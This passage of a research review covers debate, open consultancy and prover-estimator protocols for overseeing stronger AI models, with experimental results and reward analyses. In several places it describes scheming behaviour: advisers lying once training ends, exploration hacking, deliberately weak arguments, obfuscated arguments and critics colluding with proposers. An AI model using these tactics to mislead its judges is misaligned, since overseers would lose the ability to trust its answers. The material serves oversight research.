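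Those rates come from advisers who had to defend whatever answer they were given. An adviser that chooses its answers to please the judge will give wrong answers when the judge finds them convincing. The judge will probably catch fewer of these, which would make checking less useful than the calculation suggests.

A user who trusts the adviser without asking for justifications takes a different risk, because they rely on it to give the answer it would have defended in training. A scheming model that can tell when training has ended may have no reason to give that answer. A judge who still asks for justifications can at least reject a lie that is hard to defend.

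Roger lists some dangers that no choice between the two methods removes, and he thinks debate shares them:

- A model might cause a catastrophe with a few actions before training corrects its behaviour. In a debate, it could do this by deliberately arguing badly for the answer it wants to lose.
- A model might avoid ever trying good arguments during training. Training reinforces only what the model tries, so it would have nothing to build on. Researchers call this exploration hacking.
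- A model might be so persuasive that it can argue equally well for right and wrong answers.

Training the judge can also leave the adviser without a useful reward. If the judge learns that the adviser is right 95% of the time, it may start rating every answer at 95%. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward, so the adviser can't learn from it. Roger therefore wants the judge to rate each answer as if it had been picked at random rather than chosen by the adviser.

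To produce such a judge, he would find similar questions with known answers, assign the adviser a side at random, and train the judge to tell whether that side is correct. Open consultancy with a trained judge therefore depends on ordinary consultancy for part of its training.

### What the judge cannot hear from one side

Khan made the most detailed objections to the post, in comments collected on the LessWrong page *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*. He denies that an argument is equally convincing in every format. The same argument may persuade a judge who hears it alone but fail once an opponent has answered it, so each format needs its own pair of ratings.

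In a debate between two opposing answers, the judge's probabilities must add up to 100%, so any gain for one side is a loss for the other. In consultancy, the judge never hears both cases, so the rating of one doesn't constrain the rating of the other. On Khan's question about the square root of 3, a judge could rate both answers at 90% in separate sessions. He sees no reason to expect the true case to get the higher rating.

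For example, an adviser could tell a judge that the square root of 3 is the fraction 97/56. Squaring 97/56 on a calculator gives 3.0003, and the adviser could blame the difference on rounding. An opponent would point out that the claim requires 97 × 97 to equal 3 × 56 × 56, but the first is 9,409 and the second is 9,408. The judge can check both calculations but might never think to do so alone. This doesn't prove that no other fraction works, but it refutes the argument the judge was about to accept.

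Khan makes the same complaint about the toy model with noisy ratings. In that model, Roger assumes that putting the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing they are, and admits this is somewhat unrealistic. Khan replies that the assumption removes the whole point of debate. He also thinks Roger focuses on the easy case, in which the truth is more convincing and both kinds of consultancy should work, rather than on the questions where a free choice of answer helps a schemer.

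Khan and Roger disagree partly because they study different problems. Khan says he comes from scalable oversight, where the difficulty is that the expert knows much more than the judge. He associates Roger's approach with AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are scheming. The main limits in control are the scheming itself and how much checking people can do. Khan accepts open consultancy as a better baseline for control.

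In his reply, Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart models, especially on tasks where a chain of thought doesn't help much, because the interaction between arguments often matters. He also conceded that he may have overstated its advantage over ordinary consultancy. But he thought it was unclear when these problems would start to matter and for which tasks, and he wanted experiments to find out. He was not convinced that judges need to give accurate probabilities, as long as the final answer is right.

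He also argued that users should be able to identify the kinds of questions on which a judge's ratings carry no information, and avoid asking an adviser about them. This is the weakest part of his reply. A judge that would find two opposite cases equally convincing might notice the problem if it heard both, but in open consultancy it hears only one. Developers could look for such questions in a test set with known answers, but they would have to assume that the judge has the same weaknesses on questions nobody can answer.

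Debate also depends on a competent opponent. When an audience member asked Michael whether training models to win debates would also train them to manipulate people, he said that researchers have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. He added that judges could enforce rules of good faith. A judge working with an open adviser could enforce such rules too, but would have to spot violations alone.

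### Training a model to convince

The researcher who had defended the 50–50 experiments as a way to study debate expected the comparison to become more interesting once training let models pick their own answers. Consultancy might close much of the gap with debate during training, or the two methods might produce models that make different kinds of mistakes. An experiment on fixed pairs of answers would miss both possibilities. In his October 2024 talk, Michael said that debate studies had so far shown mainly that judges could become more accurate, while the goal was to make the models more accurate.

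The toy models assume which side is more convincing, so they cannot establish whether a model trained to convince a judge comes to defend answers it thinks are wrong. Even if researchers trained an open adviser and it stayed honest, that could be luck, because the model may have begun with honest habits that training gave it little reason to change. Roger therefore suggests a harder test that adds a small reward for bad answers. If the adviser still stays honest, the judge's approval is probably pulling it towards the truth.

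Roger also describes a version that needs no training. A model writes eight arguments for each of two answers, and the experimenter submits the argument the judge finds most convincing. This in effect gives the adviser perfect knowledge of the judge's preferences, which removes the uncertainty that Roger expects to keep a real adviser honest.

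## One debater chooses and the other must oppose

In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, chooses which answer to defend. The other, the antagonist, must oppose that answer even if both debaters agree with it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared this design with open consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses an answer and argues for it to the judge without an opponent.

### Does the method amplify mistakes?

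Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a capable model believes a wrong answer. If it can persuade a weaker judge of whatever it believes, training on the judge's verdicts will reward its mistakes along with its correct answers, making the model more likely to repeat those mistakes.

For example, one arithmetic question in the study is how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The answer is 5. Suppose a model correctly works out that Joy needs 300 minutes, but forgets to convert them into hours and answers 300. (The options in the study were short computer programs, replaced here with plain numbers for simplicity.) In open consultancy, the model can take the judge through its correct multiplication and never mention the units. In open debate, the antagonist has to defend 5, so it has every reason to point out that the answer should be in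 hours.

Randomly assigned answers measure this poorly, because most of the wrong ones are not mistakes the model would make itself. An experimenter has to look at the questions the model gets wrong on its own.

### Relabelling the assigned debates

Kenton and colleagues did this without running any new debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 had already argued both sides of 128 questions in each of the nine tasks, and all four judge models had judged the debates in the eight text-only tasks. The researchers relabelled these debates according to the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, with access to the article if there was one.

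Suppose Alice had defended 5 hours, the correct answer, and Bob 300. If Gemini Pro 1.5 answers 5 when asked directly, Alice becomes the protagonist, and the debate counts as one where the protagonist was right. If it answers 300, Bob becomes the protagonist, and the same debate counts as one where the protagonist was wrong. For consultancy, the experimenters kept only the session in which the consultant defended the model's direct answer.

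The model's direct answers were usually right, so there were fairly few mistakes to study. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other figures.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Direct answers that were right | Questions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (only the debaters see the article) | 3 | 88% | About 46 of 384 |
| Closed (the judge sees everything) | 5 | 84% | About 102 of 640 |
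| Multimodal (text with images) | 1 | 71% | About 37 of 128 |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so on the multimodal task the judge was the same model as the debaters. That comparison therefore doesn't test a weak judge supervising a stronger model.

Relabelling also fixes one result in advance. A judge who correctly picked 5 hours in the assigned debate is still right after the experimenters decide which debater to call the protagonist. The judges' overall accuracy in open debate therefore has to match their accuracy in assigned debate, apart from tiny differences in how the experimenters handled invalid replies. The match is not evidence that letting a debater choose makes no difference.

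The judge's score in open consultancy can differ from the score in assigned consultancy, because open consultancy leaves out half the sessions, mostly ones in which the consultant defended a wrong answer. Leaving them out raises the score even if the judge is no better at spotting errors.

### How judges treated right and wrong choices

The relabelled data are informative when split by whether the model chose the right answer. The table gives the results from the corrected version of the study.

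| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| How often the judge sided with the chosen answer | At least as often as in open debate, on every type of task | Less often, or equally often |
| Judge's accuracy when the chosen answer was right | High | Somewhat lower |
| Judge's accuracy when the chosen answer was wrong | Low | Much higher than in open consultancy |
| Overall accuracy, extractive tasks | Higher | Lower |
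| Overall accuracy, other tasks | Higher for the weaker judges | About equal for the strongest judge, lower for the weaker ones |

In open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Such a judge's verdicts give no information about whether the consultant is right. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of the consultant's answers, right or wrong, will be 90% accurate when the consultant is right and 10% accurate when the consultant is wrong.

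The antagonist made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also persuaded the judge to reject some correct answers. This is unsurprising, because the antagonist was defending a wrong answer in about 84% of the debates on the closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback because they think the ability to notice when the stronger model is wrong may matter most for supervising it.

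An opponent doesn't always keep the judge from choosing the wrong answer, though. Researchers read 24 debates from the closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, had chosen wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the winner had interpreted it in a way that suited its answer.

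Judges also caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when they were assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that harder questions are the reason. When the consultant was right, judges did about equally well in open and assigned consultancy.

The similarity on right answers is almost guaranteed. On the extractive tasks, the model would have chosen the right answer in 88% of the sessions in which the experimenters assigned it. Even if judges accepted the right answer 30 percentage points less often in the other 12%, the two averages would differ by less than 4 points.

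The difference on wrong answers is more informative, because only about 12% of those sessions overlap. Question difficulty could explain it, but a model might also argue better for an answer it believes. In open consultancy, all the wrong answers are ones the model gave when asked directly, while most of the assigned wrong answers are not. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the questions on which the model holds mistaken beliefs are also the hard ones.

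### When the less accurate judge is more useful

An invented example shows how open debate can score lower overall and still give better feedback. Suppose the adviser is right on 84% of questions, as Gemini Pro 1.5 was on the closed tasks. The other figures are made up:

- The consultancy judge is accurate 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 20% of the time when the adviser is wrong.
- The debate judge is accurate 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 50% of the time when the adviser is wrong.

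The consultancy judge's overall accuracy is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 20% = 78.8%, and the debate judge's is 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 50% = 75.2%. Out of 1,000 questions, their verdicts divide as follows.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the adviser | 840 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 84% |
| Consultancy judge | 756 | 84 | 128 | 32 | 78.8% |
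| Debate judge | 672 | 168 | 80 | 80 | 75.2% |

Someone who wants answers should look at the last column and trust the adviser, even when the debate judge votes against it. Of the 248 answers the judge rejects, 168 (68%) are right. The debate is useful to this person only as a warning. If they have time to check all the rejected answers, they will find half of the adviser's mistakes.

With these judges, debate beats consultancy if the adviser is right less than 75% of the time, and beats blind trust if the adviser is right less than about 71%. With an assigned consultant, who is right half the time, the consultancy judge would score 55%. The difference between 55% and 78.8% comes entirely from changing which sessions count.

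For training, the number of wrong answers the judge accepts matters more, because each one rewards a mistake. That number falls from 128 in consultancy (12.8% of all questions) to 80 in debate (8%). The judge must also keep accepting right answers, since it could eliminate bad rewards by rejecting everything. It approves 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones in consultancy, compared with 80% and 50% in debate, so the gap grows from 10 points to 30. A judge that always trusted the adviser would give the best answers in the table but no training signal, because it would approve right and wrong answers alike.

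Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is zero for any judge whose verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used it to check that their results did not merely reflect how often each judge said yes. They had seen Claude Opus 4.5 agree every time when it judged a lone Claude Opus 4.6 on logic puzzles, which would give it an accuracy of 60.8% and a J of zero.

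Even a 30-point difference does not guarantee that training would correct the model's mistakes, because the difference compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. In the example, the debate judge is right half the time on the questions the protagonist gets wrong, so the protagonist wins half of those debates. If it had defended the true answer against an opponent making the case it used to make, it would have won the other half instead, so switching to the truth would gain it nothing on average. The judge has to be right on more than half of these questions for its verdicts to push the model towards the right answers. The 50% in this example is therefore borderline, though much better than 20%.

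### Why not just trust the adviser?

After Kenton and colleagues posted a summary of the study on the Alignment Forum in July 2024, Roger commented that he thought the judges in open consultancy were too suspicious. On the closed and multimodal tasks, they seemed to do only about as well as they did alone, yet any judge weaker than Gemini Pro 1.5 could have scored higher by accepting the consultant's answer every time. The judges had good reason to be suspicious, since they couldn't know that the consultant was honest, but their suspicion seemed to keep them from getting much of the benefit of the consultant's better information.

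Kenton replied that the comment had prompted his team to check its code and that they had found a bug. They had used the weak judge's direct answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which consultancy sessions to keep. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, they had kept the sessions in which Gemini Pro 1.5 was defending GPT-3.5's own direct answer. An adviser selected this way is right only as often as GPT-3.5 is, so a judge that trusted it completely would do no better than GPT-3.5 alone. This probably explains the pattern Roger had noticed.

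After the bug fix, the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly that of Gemini Pro 1.5's own direct answers. The fix could not affect accuracy in debate, which stayed the same. Most of the time, the judges were going along with the consultant, not wasting its good advice as it had first appeared.

The correction made open debate look worse compared with open consultancy. In the original version, overall accuracy on the closed and multimodal tasks was about the same for both methods, but in the corrected version the weaker judges do better with open consultancy. In *Open consultancy*, Roger had urged debate researchers to check that their methods improve on letting a single adviser choose the answer. Open debate fails that test on overall accuracy. Kenton agreed that it was "kinda bad" for debate to do somewhat worse.

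But he defended treating the judge's verdict, rather than the adviser's answer, as the experiment's output. The accuracy of a trusted adviser is just the model's accuracy when someone asks it a question, which the experimenters already knew. In training, the feedback comes from the judge. Roger agreed that reporting the score for blind trust would capture nothing about training, and that the published results came closer to capturing it but didn't fully do so.

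That settles less than it might seem to, because Roger and Kenton had different failures in mind. Roger sees open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, so he wasn't surprised that it did badly when the model believed something false, and he doesn't expect it to catch such mistakes. It is meant for models that know the answer more often than their supervisors do and might hide it. Kenton's experiment is about models that are honestly mistaken. Trusting the adviser in that case gives a good score today but doesn't reduce the 12%, 16% or 29% of answers that are wrong.

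Roger also said he was unclear what open debate was meant to add to ordinary debate. In this experiment, both use the same transcripts, so open debate adds only a way of sorting them. Sorting them is still useful because the judge's average score doesn't show how the judge treats the model's own mistakes. Open debate would add more in training, where the protagonist could learn from the verdicts which answers to choose.

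### A protagonist that wants to win

Kenton and colleagues did not test what such a protagonist would learn. No model in the experiment chose an answer knowing it would have to defend that answer, so none had anything to gain from choosing a wrong one.

A protagonist that wanted to win might choose differently. Debaters in this study had a limit of 150 words per turn, so such a protagonist could look for false answers that are quick to state and slow to refute. It could also look for logic puzzles like those in which the judge had failed to follow a correct objection. The judge would then face fewer careless mistakes like the 300 hours, and more errors that the protagonist had chosen because the judge would miss them. Open debate might keep its advantage over open consultancy, since the antagonist could still object, but the relabelled debates can't show whether it would.

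The judges did not know about the choice either. The instructions for consultancy described an adviser who "argues for the correct or incorrect answer". In debates, the judge knew which debater defended which answer, but not which answer the model preferred. A judge who knew that the model had chosen one side and was usually right would probably give that side more credit. This could recover some of the right answers that the antagonist persuaded the judge to reject. It could also make judges defer to the model again, which is what made open consultancy so bad at catching errors.

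The developers had trained these models to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this may handicap a debater that has to argue for something it doesn't believe. In open debate, any such handicap always falls on the antagonist, because it has to defend the answer the model rejected. When the protagonist is wrong, the antagonist has to argue convincingly for a correct answer that the same model failed to recognise. It is therefore encouraging that judges still caught many more errors in open debate than in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful, which might argue more skilfully against both right and wrong answers.

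Kenton told Roger that letting both debaters choose freely would probably be a fairer comparison with open consultancy, where the model never has to defend an answer it would not choose. It would also remove many of the false objections that lead the judge away from correct answers in open debate. But two copies of the same model will often choose the same wrong answer, and then the judge never hears the case for the right one.

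At Kenton's suggestion, Elasky and colleagues later let the critic agree with the proposer's answer, which the proposer still chose freely. One commenter objected that this was no longer adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. The commenter thought open consultancy might be the more realistic baseline, but that research on scalable oversight still has to test models that are really trying to win.

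## The second model may agree or give a probability

If the critic may agree with the proposer, no rule forces either model to argue for something it thinks is false. Elasky and Nakasako favored allowing agreement in *Inference-time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks* (February 2026), saying that nobody should want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. Irving and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2018 for letting debaters choose their own answers.

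In open debate, the antagonist has to argue even against correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues found that it persuaded judges to reject some of them. A critic that is free to agree could endorse those answers instead. But when both models are wrong, the judge may hear no objection.

### When two models each propose a solution

Elasky and Nakasako first tried the freest version, in which two copies of a model each wrote and defended their own solution. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. For comparison, they also had each copy defend its solution with no exchange between them, and showed some judges only the two solutions.

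Debate did worse than separate defences on a set of programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no speeches, 39% after separate defences and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after separate defences but only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

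They also tested debates with one proposer and one critic. Across both designs, two pairs of models and two kinds of task, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. They later dropped the two-proposer design because debaters judged only on their own solutions had no reason to engage with each other.

### A critic who decides before the speeches

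In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues kept the single proposer and used stronger models. The procedure was as follows:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, a second copy of the same model, examines the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree.
3. Both models give two rounds of speeches. They speak simultaneously in each round, so neither can reply to the other until the next one, and neither may switch sides.
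4. A weaker judge, who can see the whole task and the solution, rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the model must work out a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured cells with every cell correct. Neither the judges nor the debaters in these experiments were trained on the accuracy of the verdicts.

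Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which a judge cannot raise much by always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", precision (P) is the share of solutions the judge calls correct that really are correct, and recall (R) is the share of correct solutions that the judge calls correct. The F1 score for that verdict is 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for the verdict "incorrect".

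The judge described earlier that always agreed, with an accuracy of 60.8%, has an F1 score of about 76% for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 38%. (Elasky reported this in a forum reply as Opus 4.5's result in consultancy, but the published table gives that judge a macro-F1 of 61.5%, which it could not have reached by always agreeing.)

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Change in points |
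|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 83.3% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 76.6% | 90.6% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 61.5% | 77.3% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 77.7% | 79.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 74.1% | 73.9% | −0.2 |

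The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. With samples this size, Elasky and colleagues could have missed gains of up to about three to five points in those two pairings.

### Fewer wrong solutions accepted

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that these false endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three pairings where debate helped. The figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, which makes the effect look small. Combined with the published changes in accuracy, they suggest that judges rejected roughly 23 to 28 more of every 100 wrong solutions and still accepted about as many right ones.

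In the open debates of 2024, by contrast, judges caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. The difference may partly be because Elasky and colleagues' critic did not have to invent objections to correct solutions. But they did not test a critic that was forced to disagree, and their models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A critic's agreement can also be useful. Opus 4.5 rejected solutions too often when it judged them without any speeches. Adding the critic's opening statement made it accept correct solutions 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones only 8.5 points more often. An antagonist that always had to attack the solution could hardly have had this effect.

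Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict as before 94–99% of the time. They suggest labelling answers with a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another checks the answer once and the judge decides. They did not test whether later speeches would help during training.

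The extra computing time spent on the critic does not seem to explain the gain. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, who defended a separate solution, to the ordinary consultancy. This did not significantly change the larger Qwen judge's score, and it lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

The benefit of debate depended on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through the solution themselves. With a simpler prompt, the 35B Qwen judge's score in consultancy rose from 69.2% to 77.4%, and the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a 122B judge, the same size as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points. In both cases, consultancy scores improved and debate scores barely changed.

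### When the critic's help is usable

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that separated the three pairings in which debate helped from the other two. In all five, models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, with models that solved 60–74% of the tasks judging 76–91% of the solutions correctly, so this advantage couldn't explain the difference.

They propose two conditions instead. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was at most 0.7 points better than the judge.

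One programming problem shows how the critic can help. The task was to build a tree (a branching structure that starts from a root) with n nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees, one for each node, add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the nodes except the root are attached directly to it. With three nodes, for example, the root's subtree contains three nodes and the other two subtrees contain one each, for a total of five.

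Without the critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the lower limit and suggested n = 3, s = 3, an impossible input that the program would not reject. The judge then only had to check this claim instead of finding the mistake unaided. It worked out the limit for itself, traced the input and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote what looked like a table of checks and stated that the program treated zero as a special case. The program contained no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

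Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how common this was, recording whether the judge had checked anything itself. The table covers only cases where the judge's verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Judge checked after consultancy | Judge checked after debate | Judge checked after the critic's opening alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
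| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The table supports their explanation but cannot establish it. It covers only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The rates leave out wrong verdicts, so they do not show how often a judge checked before the critic misled it.

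Elasky and colleagues added olympiad mathematics in June 2026, which complicates the picture:

| Debater and judge, mathematics | Judge sees the answer only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 57.5% |

Debate now helped gpt-oss by the original measure, the comparison with consultancy. But the judge did just as well when it saw the answer without any speeches. The proposer's one-sided defence had made the judge worse, and the critic only reversed that effect. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, debate also beat showing the judge the answer alone, so those gains are more convincing.

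In an earlier write-up, Elasky and colleagues called mathematics a poor testbed when only the final answer counts. Models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then find a real flaw in the reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong.

### An assistant or an opponent

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments called this critic "a scaffolded grader" and wanted tests of models that try to win. The experiment did not reward the proposer for fooling the judge, or the critic for letting that happen. The results therefore concern honest mistakes and offer little evidence about a dishonest model.

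This is a serious limitation because the judges depend on the critic. On the programming tasks, the 35B Qwen judge had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's benefit came from the critic's better judgement, which the judge was probably just "rubber stamping". A critic might be able to get a wrong solution accepted just by agreeing with it.

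Even an honest critic may miss the proposer's mistakes, because the two are copies of the same model. The judge also came from the same model family in every pairing. Another commenter suggested trying critics from other families, which might raise different objections, and Elasky and colleagues planned to test this.

The first commenter also questioned the scoring. Judges who give both verdicts fairly often tend to score better on macro-F1, so debate might score better just by making judges less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score on the programming tasks if they accepted solutions as often as the 122B–35B pairing's judge did. The results were 49.8% at the debate rate and 48.7% at the consultancy rate, a difference of about one point, whereas the measured difference was 14 points. This seems a good answer to the objection.

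On the larger objection, they agreed that their design was not adversarial. They said they wanted to train models both with it and with a zero-sum version, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For their own design, they proposed rewarding the winner and penalising the loser when the critic disagrees. When the critic agrees, neither model earns anything, and both lose points if they are wrong. They did not specify in their reply how large the rewards should be, so the table uses one point for each.

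| Critic's position | Verdict on the solution | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Disagrees | Incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Agrees | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

A critic that can prove a mistake earns a point for objecting and nothing for keeping quiet, so it has a reason not to collude with the proposer. But without an answer key, the judge's verdict determines who counts as wrong, so the critic will be rewarded for predicting the judge.

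Suppose the critic estimates a probability q that the judge will reject the solution, whatever the critic says. The critic's average score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if it objects and −q if it agrees, so objecting scores higher whenever q is above one third. At q = 40%, the critic would lose an average of 0.2 points by objecting and 0.4 by agreeing, so it should object even though the judge will probably accept the solution.

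The rules allow the critic to agree, but with these numbers the rewards sometimes give it an incentive to argue against a solution it thinks is right. That incentive is stronger if its objection makes rejection more likely, and stronger still under a zero-sum reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that the zero-sum incentive can override an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Making agreement more attractive would require different rewards, perhaps a smaller penalty when both models are wrong.

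### Stating a probability instead of opposing

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the two models compete, but the second is not told to defend the opposite answer. The first model, the prover, gives an answer and divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true, so it can agree with a claim by giving it a high probability, such as 95%.

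The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. The game is zero-sum, and the prover can also earn rewards by predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities for a claim and for its parts.

They designed this for a problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime. A fast test shows that it is not, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent must choose one range to attack. If only one range contains a factor, a guess will be wrong nine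 times out of ten, and the dishonest debater will usually win.

An estimator can instead give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that a judge could check the range the prover picks. If the prover says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. The prover cannot find the factor either, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities but does not have to find the mistake.

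Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much on average. But the two models must know similar things. Irving noted in a forum discussion that a much stronger prover could find arguments the estimator could not defend against.

An estimator can defeat an honest prover's true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many claims, if small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only for "stable" arguments. In such an argument, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

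For example, an argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to 10%. If two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, the claim that most studies say so has a ρ of only 4. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as ρ grows. With three levels of claims, it is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10. (These figures follow the July 2026 version, which corrected the definition of stability after three of the researchers found an error in the original main theorem.)

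*Prover-Estimator Debate*, the plain-language account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), leaves open how many real questions have stable arguments. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She wanted a way to tell honest but complicated arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects both can be safe without meeting that goal.

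### An attempt to train the two roles

Brown-Cohen and Irving called a working training setup the biggest open question for experiments. Guan and Hou built one using the QuALITY reading questions and described it in *When Debate Fails* (2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They started with Llama models of one billion parameters and also tried versions with three and eight billion. They used GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 in place of the human judge.

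They trained only the prover by reinforcement learning. The estimator learned directly from the judge's labels, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth (the Brier score). An estimator that always gives 50% is penalised 0.25 per claim, and better estimates lower the average. This penalty replaced the theory's zero-sum reward, under which the estimator gains when the prover loses.

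Neither model learned much. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalties fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

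Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions failed in practice: the estimates were inaccurate, the arguments were unstable, the prover did not learn to respond to the estimator, and the judge's feedback was noisy. They describe these failures as structural rather than a result of using small models, but their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. They also list small models, short debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and training the largest model for 120 steps took four days.

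Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the prover barely changed. The experiment shows that this setup failed to train the models, but it doesn't show what a capable prover would do after learning to follow the rewards. Guan and Hou say that the result does not refute the theory, and they did not test deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend first making the judge's feedback reliable and training the estimator separately, then freezing the estimator while the prover learns.

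## Whether the true or the believed side wins more often

Assigning answers helps a judge only if the debater with the correct answer tends to win, and letting a model choose its answer leads it to the truth only if the truth is easier to win with. Both rules therefore depend on honest arguments having an advantage, which researchers have measured in two ways. The correct-side advantage is the difference between a debater's results with correct and incorrect answers, and measuring it requires an answer key. The belief advantage is the difference between its results with answers it believes and answers it doesn't, and measuring it requires some way to find out what the model believes.

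### Win rates and ratings

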